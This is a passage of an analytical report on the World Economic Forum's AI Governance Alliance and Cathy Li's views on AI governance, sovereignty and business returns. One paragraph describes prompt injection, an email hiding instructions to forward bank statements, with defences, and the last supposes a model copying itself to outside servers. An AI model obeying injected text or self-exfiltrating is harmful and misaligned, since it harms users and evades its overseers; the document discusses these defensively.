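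The report contains no results from a company that has used the ACAP. The ACAP is more usable than the 2024 Presidio framework because it specifies who must sign what and when. But each company still sets its own thresholds and doesn't have to show the form to anyone outside.

### National AI strategies

The two 2026 reports with Bain are for governments and cover AI sovereignty, a country's ability to secure and control the infrastructure, data and models it depends on. *Rethinking AI Sovereignty*, from January, sorts economies into five types by their starting points and suggests a path for each. The World Economic Forum summarises the report's advice as investing where a country has an advantage and relying on trusted partners for the rest.

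The May report, *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*, places countries' options on a spectrum and proposes a framework for digital embassies. A digital embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another country's data or systems under the second country's law. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg on these terms. For a small country this can be much cheaper than building everything at home, and the copies survive if the originals are damaged or lost. But the host still controls the electricity, the network and the land, so the owner's legal control depends on good relations with the host.

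In its January 2024 paper on regulation, the Alliance asked for poorer countries to have a share in governing AI. Its later reports with Bain cover competitiveness and investment. They may be more useful to a finance ministry, but they do not address who gets a say in international rules.

### MINDS and its success stories

MINDS stands for Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel, Deployable Solutions. Organisations apply with an AI project, and the Forum judges it on impact, novelty and responsibility, which includes obeying local law. It shortlists and interviews applicants, and a council of academics and business experts picks the winners. By late 2026 it had selected 49 projects from 78 organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *MINDS* page.

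*Proof over Promise*, written with Accenture, draws on hundreds of applications from over 30 countries and on interviews with the 2025 winners. Information technology accounted for 38% of applications, and more than half the applicants had 500 employees or fewer. The report lists 33 winning projects. The battery maker CATL reports saving $140.6 million a year with AI that designs battery cells. Cambridge Industries, which works on infrastructure in African cities, cut the cost of emergency road repairs by 40% in six months. PepsiCo saves over $100,000 a year on each production line where it uses 3D cameras.

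The Forum and Accenture conclude from these cases that companies should make AI part of their strategy, redesign work around people and AI together, improve their data, modernise their technology and build in safeguards.

The University of California, San Francisco and the company SandboxAQ used AI to screen 5.6 million compounds for drugs against diseases such as Parkinson's, and picked about 7,000 for laboratory testing. Their earlier method had covered about 250,000 compounds. The report describes a 36-fold reduction in experimental effort, which appears to be 250,000 divided by 7,000. The World Economic Forum's press release described this as accelerating drug discovery "36x". Testing fewer compounds saves time at one early stage, but most of the years of drug development come later, in human trials.

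According to the press release, a Chinese energy institute also cut energy use by 95%. The report has no such figure for the institute, only a 50% cut in its price forecasting error and some extra revenue. The published selection process does not include an audit of the claimed gains. Applicants have good reason to submit their most impressive numbers, because winners get publicity through the Forum's media and events, and some, such as KPMG and SAP, sell the kind of system they won with.

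Even if every figure were right, the cases could not show what a typical company gains. If 1,000 companies tried AI and 50 did very well, a prize for the best projects would go to the same companies whether the other 950 made a modest profit or lost money. The Forum concedes that its applicants selected themselves and are not a representative sample.

The five lessons have the same problem. The report claims that companies that focus narrowly on technology or quick returns "consistently struggle" to expand their use of AI, but it has no comparison group of failed projects. Many failed projects may also have had a strategy, good data and staff training.

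### Independent figures on returns

Surveys that include ordinary companies report much weaker results. The Forum itself published one example in *Beyond the AI pilot* (2026), an article by Muhammad Sohail of Vilnius University of Applied Sciences. The article cites a 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About two-thirds of their firms actively used AI, but roughly 89% reported no measurable improvement in labour productivity over the previous three years. If the 89% refers to all the firms, at most about one in six of those using AI reported a gain.

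Sohail also cites MIT researchers who examined hundreds of corporate AI projects and found that only about 5% of generative AI pilots had a measurable financial effect. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had at least some effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown.

AI use is less common than the Forum's reports might suggest. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This share is lower than in the executive survey, probably because the Census Bureau includes many small firms. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, so MINDS draws many of its applicants from a part of the economy where AI is already common.

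The MINDS winners may still be reporting their gains accurately, because a saving of $100,000 on a production line would be too small to show up in the productivity of a company as large as PepsiCo. The executives were also looking back over three years, and for most of that time companies had much weaker AI than they have now, so returns may be rising. Small businesses are more positive. In a Goldman Sachs survey that Sohail cites, 93% of owners who use AI report a benefit, though an owner's impression is weaker evidence than financial accounts.

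The Forum could test its lessons with material it already has. It could publish the results of the applicants it turned down and revisit the 33 projects in a year or two to see which gains lasted.

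## Cathy Li's public views on AI and its governance, 2023 to 2026

Many people contribute to the Alliance's reports, so Li's own opinions are easier to find in her interviews and in the articles she writes for the Forum's website, though the articles usually have a co-author, often from a consulting firm. *We must come together to ensure an AI future* argued for the Alliance in June 2023. Li may have written it with Jurgens, which would make it one of her earliest articles for the site, but the Forum's page for it names only Jurgens, so it is better evidence of the Forum's reasoning than of hers.

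### Risks and open models

In November 2023 Li published an article in Chinese on responsible AI. According to the summary on her World Economic Forum page, systems such as GPT-4 bring potential dangers, including lost jobs and growing inequality, that companies and governments need to watch closely.

Li discussed the risks of AI in early 2024, in ET Edge Insights' *From short-term risks to long-term impacts, WEF's Cathy Li discusses AI governance*. The short-term risks she named were criminals using AI to attack computer systems, deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and threats to privacy. In the long term, she said, people worry about not fully understanding how such a powerful technology works. She did not say whether short-term or long-term risks deserved more attention. She also said that experts expect advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change.

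When the interviewer asked why people fear AI, Li compared it to the printing press and the internet, which had also caused alarm. She said that people are good at handling such challenges: "We invent the tools, so we know how to make them safe."

This is a weak argument. The people who built printing presses could explain what every part did. But in October 2024 Li told another interviewer that nobody really knows how the "black box" inside a large language model works, and that it is hard to trace an answer back to the data behind it. If so, a model's makers do not learn how to make it safe just by inventing it. Past success is also a poor guide to whether we can avoid a disaster that would only have to happen once.

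She pointed out that defenders against cyberattacks can use AI too. She recommended security systems that learn from new attacks as they happen, more research, and sharing information between organisations. But she didn't say whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, which largely determines how serious the risk is.

Li also described the dispute over open and closed models without taking a side. She made much the same points as the Alliance's January 2024 paper on regulation, and added that open models make AI safer in the long run because more people can improve it. Asked about the EU's exemption for open models, she said it was meant to keep encouraging new ideas and that the rules might change as the technology improved. She sounded mildly in favour. She made the exemption sound broader than it is, because the AI Act still places duties on the most capable open models.

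### The case for governing AI together

Li takes a clear side on who should make the rules. She has made her case in pieces, most fully in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, which appeared just after the October 2024 white paper. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Companies know the most about AI. They build it, and outsiders typically spend six to 12 months in the dark when a new technology arrives.
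2. Governments have the authority to make rules but struggle to keep up. AI moves faster than regulation, and few experts also understand a particular country's strategy.
3. AI crosses borders. Strict rules in some places achieve less if other countries are "a sort of Wild West", and industry leaders worry about the cost of complying with many different regimes.
4. Governments should therefore create formal channels for companies to help develop flexible rules, and should coordinate those rules internationally. Academics and civil society groups should take part as well.

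In an article for CEDA, an Australian policy organisation, she repeated the third step and argued that aligned rules would also build trust and help more countries benefit from AI. The article, *Shaping the future of AI through international collaboration and ethical standards*, mostly summarises the October paper.

The first two steps are largely true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Governments need information from companies, but they can get it without letting companies help write the rules. Drug regulators, for example, depend on trials that manufacturers run, and the law requires manufacturers to hand over the results.

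Suppose a developer finds in its own tests that a new model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. In a voluntary group, the developer can decide whether to mention this. If the law required it to report such results, the regulator would learn about the problem, and the developer would have no vote on what happened next.

Li could reply that companies know which rules are workable. A rule that requires a test nobody can perform protects no one, and companies would probably be the first to notice the mistake, so there is good reason to consult them. But "co-develop", her word for what companies and governments should do, seems to go further than consultation, and she does not explain who would decide if the two sides disagreed. Her proposal is close to what many governments already do if they keep the final say, but it gives companies a veto if governments need their agreement.

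Her argument about borders also has a gap, because coordination only prevents a Wild West if the common standard is high enough, and Li has not proposed one. If 20 countries all agreed to require no safety tests, their citizens would have no protection even though the rules matched. She also told ET Edge Insights that technology should reflect local culture and social values, which is difficult under uniform rules. Countries could share testing methods and still set their own limits, but she does not discuss how much should be common.

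### Corporate influence on the Alliance

The main objection to this model, made by Gleckman, is that companies gain influence over public decisions without becoming accountable for them. Voters can remove a minister who writes a bad rule, but not a company's representative, who answers to an employer and can leave the group at any time. Gleckman does not discuss the Alliance, so the objection needs to be checked against the Alliance's record.

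When The Innovator asked whether any company could join the Alliance, Li said it had to be a Forum member, though the Forum also offered webinars to a wider audience. Member companies provide most of the Forum's money, so the companies in the Alliance help fund the organisation that runs it. Governments, academics and civil society groups take part by invitation.

Li also encouraged government officials to join as "a shortcut" to understanding AI. The advice is practical for officials with little time and no technical background. But they would learn about AI partly from companies their government may have to regulate, and could come to share those companies' view of which problems matter and which rules are realistic, which is how regulatory capture can happen even when everyone involved is honest.

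In the Presidio AI Framework, the World Economic Forum names seven project fellows, all of whom worked for IBM. It thanks a separate working group for "critical input and feedback to the drafts", which suggests that the fellows and Forum staff did most of the writing. The first source in the paper's notes is a publication by IBM's AI ethics board on the risks of foundation models. Gary Cohn, IBM's vice-chairman, called the company "the knowledge partner for this paper series" in the press release, although Accenture worked on the regulation paper.

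The working group was broader, with 61 members. Of these, 39 came from companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Huawei and Tencent. Another 13 came from universities and research institutes, and nine from non-profit or professional bodies. None was listed as a government official. A different group covered regulation, but officials could have benefited from a say in a paper on how to make models safe.

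The nine included the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models; EleutherAI, which builds open models; Creative Commons, which promotes open licences; and DataKind, which helps charities use data. Not all of the nine were natural allies of business, which counts against Gleckman's suspicion that founders choose only participants who are friendly to companies. It is hard to tell how much influence these groups had, because the paper doesn't record who proposed what or which suggestions the drafters turned down.

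IBM's part in the paper does not make the paper's advice wrong. The framework recommends no IBM product, and its comparison of release types covers the drawbacks of closed models as well as open ones. Any bias is more likely to be in what the paper leaves out, because a firm that sells advice on managing AI has more reason to recommend extra documentation and testing than to ask whether some models should be kept off the market.

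The consultation for the October 2024 paper was wider. Li told The Innovator that over 110 people from 27 countries had taken part, with more than 700 written comments, 20 one-to-one interviews and six meetings. The paper advises governments to fund civil society groups and include them in new task forces. This would also make capture harder, since officials could consult experts who do not work for the industry. The Alliance could follow the same advice by paying for project fellows from universities and charities, and by publishing the comments it receives.

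Some governments see a benefit in taking part. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said in the January 2024 press release that her country had joined so that it and its region would not have to "play catch up" on AI governance. A small country may have few other chances to question the companies that build the leading models. That is a good argument for a forum where governments and companies meet, though such a forum doesn't require the companies to help write Rwanda's laws.

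The Forum's leadership has accepted part of the general criticism. Digital Watch's *Welcoming Remarks and Special Address* (2026) reports that Larry Fink, the Forum's co-chair and the head of the investment company BlackRock, opened the January 2026 meeting in Davos by arguing that the Forum as a whole had to regain public trust through wider participation and more transparency.

### Access and sovereignty

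Li has most consistently argued for wider access to AI in poorer countries. In a January 2024 statement released by the World Economic Forum (2024), she said the Alliance was "uniquely positioned" to widen access to AI resources and called on governments, companies and local communities to work together. Around the same time, she told ET Edge Insights that most powerful models were built on English, Chinese and Spanish, and that India should be able to build models for its own languages.

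By October 2024 the Alliance had a programme that Li described as helping governments review their national AI strategies against eight components: data, computing power, models, applications, talent, innovation, industry and governance. The checklist is sensible, but a government with a good strategy for computing power may still lack the money to buy it.

In January 2025 she discussed AI and the metaverse with Siddharth Zarabi of Business Today at Davos, and access also came up. The description of *How AI And The Metaverse Will Shape Our Future* (Zarabi, 2025) mentions the Forum's efforts to make sure that technology benefits everyone.

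A year later, access had become part of the debate on sovereignty. Li told Euronews that most countries could not build every layer of AI at home, and that trying to would be bad for the planet (Davies, 2026, *AI sovereignty requires partnerships, not isolation, says World Economic Forum's AI chief*). She recommended "strategic interdependence", the mix of domestic investment and partnerships that the Forum and Bain had proposed that month. She praised European countries for working together across borders, but said start-ups there often find it easier to enter the American market than to expand within the EU.

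During the same meeting she moderated a session on digital embassies with Malaysia's digital minister and a Swiss state secretary. An official in the audience asked whether the Forum's framework would distinguish between kinds of government data. Li called this the first question any government had to answer, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). She suggested that a country could store its training data and train its models at home, and run the finished models abroad.

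This would protect the training data but not the data users send to the model. If a health ministry trained a model on patient records at home and ran it in a Swiss data centre, a doctor's question might include a patient's symptoms and test results, which would then leave the country.

Li addressed this problem the next month in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, an article written with a partner at the consulting firm Bain (Li and Mueller, 2026). They wrote that the United States and China attract about 65% of the world's AI investment, and that sharing data centres could help other countries take part in AI development. But they warned that sharing is not automatically cheaper or safer. They said that before signing an agreement, a country should ask which law applies in a conflict, who can physically enter the building, and how the host will protect data during processing.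 They also want regular audits and a workable way to leave the agreement.

Li wants protections between countries to be enforceable, with continuing proof that they work, but she asks for flexibility and cooperation in the rules for companies that build models. Yet a government that depends on a foreign model is in much the same position as one that depends on a foreign data centre, and would have similar reasons to want audits and a way to end the arrangement.

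In May 2026 Li and Mueller also signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), where they urged governments to bring public bodies and companies together to plan infrastructure.

### Safety and adoption in 2026

At Davos in 2026, Li criticised some of the executives the Forum brings together. She told Euronews that cutting entry-level jobs because of AI was "the biggest mistake you will make", and that companies should pair younger employees, who are used to AI, with experienced managers. She also said AI should serve humanity and not just corporate profits.

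Her advice on jobs may be right for business as a whole but still fail to persuade individual companies. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can try to recruit experienced people from competitors later. If every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to recruit. Li appealed to companies' own interests and did not propose a subsidy or rule that would change those interests.

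Li has been more cautious about AI agents. In the foreword to the World Economic Forum's November 2025 report on agents, she and Roshan Gya of Capgemini Invent advised companies to start small. In March 2026, Li and her colleague Benjamin Larsen wrote in the Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* that an assistant is more useful if it remembers someone's emails, documents and calendar, but that anyone who takes control of it gets all of that information at once.

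One way to do that is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an email might contain invisible instructions to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. Li and Larsen recommend that people approve actions with serious consequences, that no single agent have access to every critical system, and that companies keep logs. With those limits, the assistant would have to ask before sending the statements, or would not have access to them. They also warn that when agents' abilities grow faster than governance, users have to judge complicated risks themselves.

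In May she told CGTN's *BizTalk special on AI Ep. 1* (2026) that putting AI to work would take years, even though the technology was developing very quickly. The foreword she co-signed that month for the World Economic Forum's second report on AI agents said that their spread had outpaced existing governance frameworks.

Two articles from June 2026 show how much Li's emphasis varies with the subject and the co-author. In *The AI-first operating system* (Li and Römer, 2026), she and Michael Römer, a senior partner at the consulting firm Kearney, urged companies to rebuild themselves around AI instead of adding it to existing work. They describe insurance work that once took 28 days and now takes under three hours, and teams of fewer than 10 people. They mention safety a few times in passing, for example when they refer to hiring AI safety engineers and deciding where human judgement is necessary.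 Li had warned about entry-level jobs five months earlier, but the article does not discuss what happens to employees whose work disappears.

The other article, *Building safer systems for a changing digital future* (Inman Grant, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), argues that companies should anticipate online harms while designing a product and keep looking for new ones after its release. Its main examples are child protection and fraud. Julie Inman Grant is Australia's online safety regulator. Li also discussed children in an article she published for Safer Internet Day in February, according to her World Economic Forum page, which reports that 64% of teenagers use AI chatbots.

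None of these articles and interviews takes a position on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or whether governments should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. Jurgens's 2023 article lists misalignment with human values and an uncontrollable "singularity" among people's concerns, but does not assess them. Li discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, in NDTV's *WEF's Cathy Li on The Golden Age of AI*, recorded at Davos in 2026, and may have said more about these questions there.

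In print, she comes closest in her article with Inman Grant. For threats that nobody yet understands well, Li and her co-authors recommend that an organisation agree in advance on warning signs, who can act when one appears, and how to compensate the people affected. An AI developer could use the same method to decide when to shut down a model that had started copying itself to outside servers, but the article applies it only to online safety.
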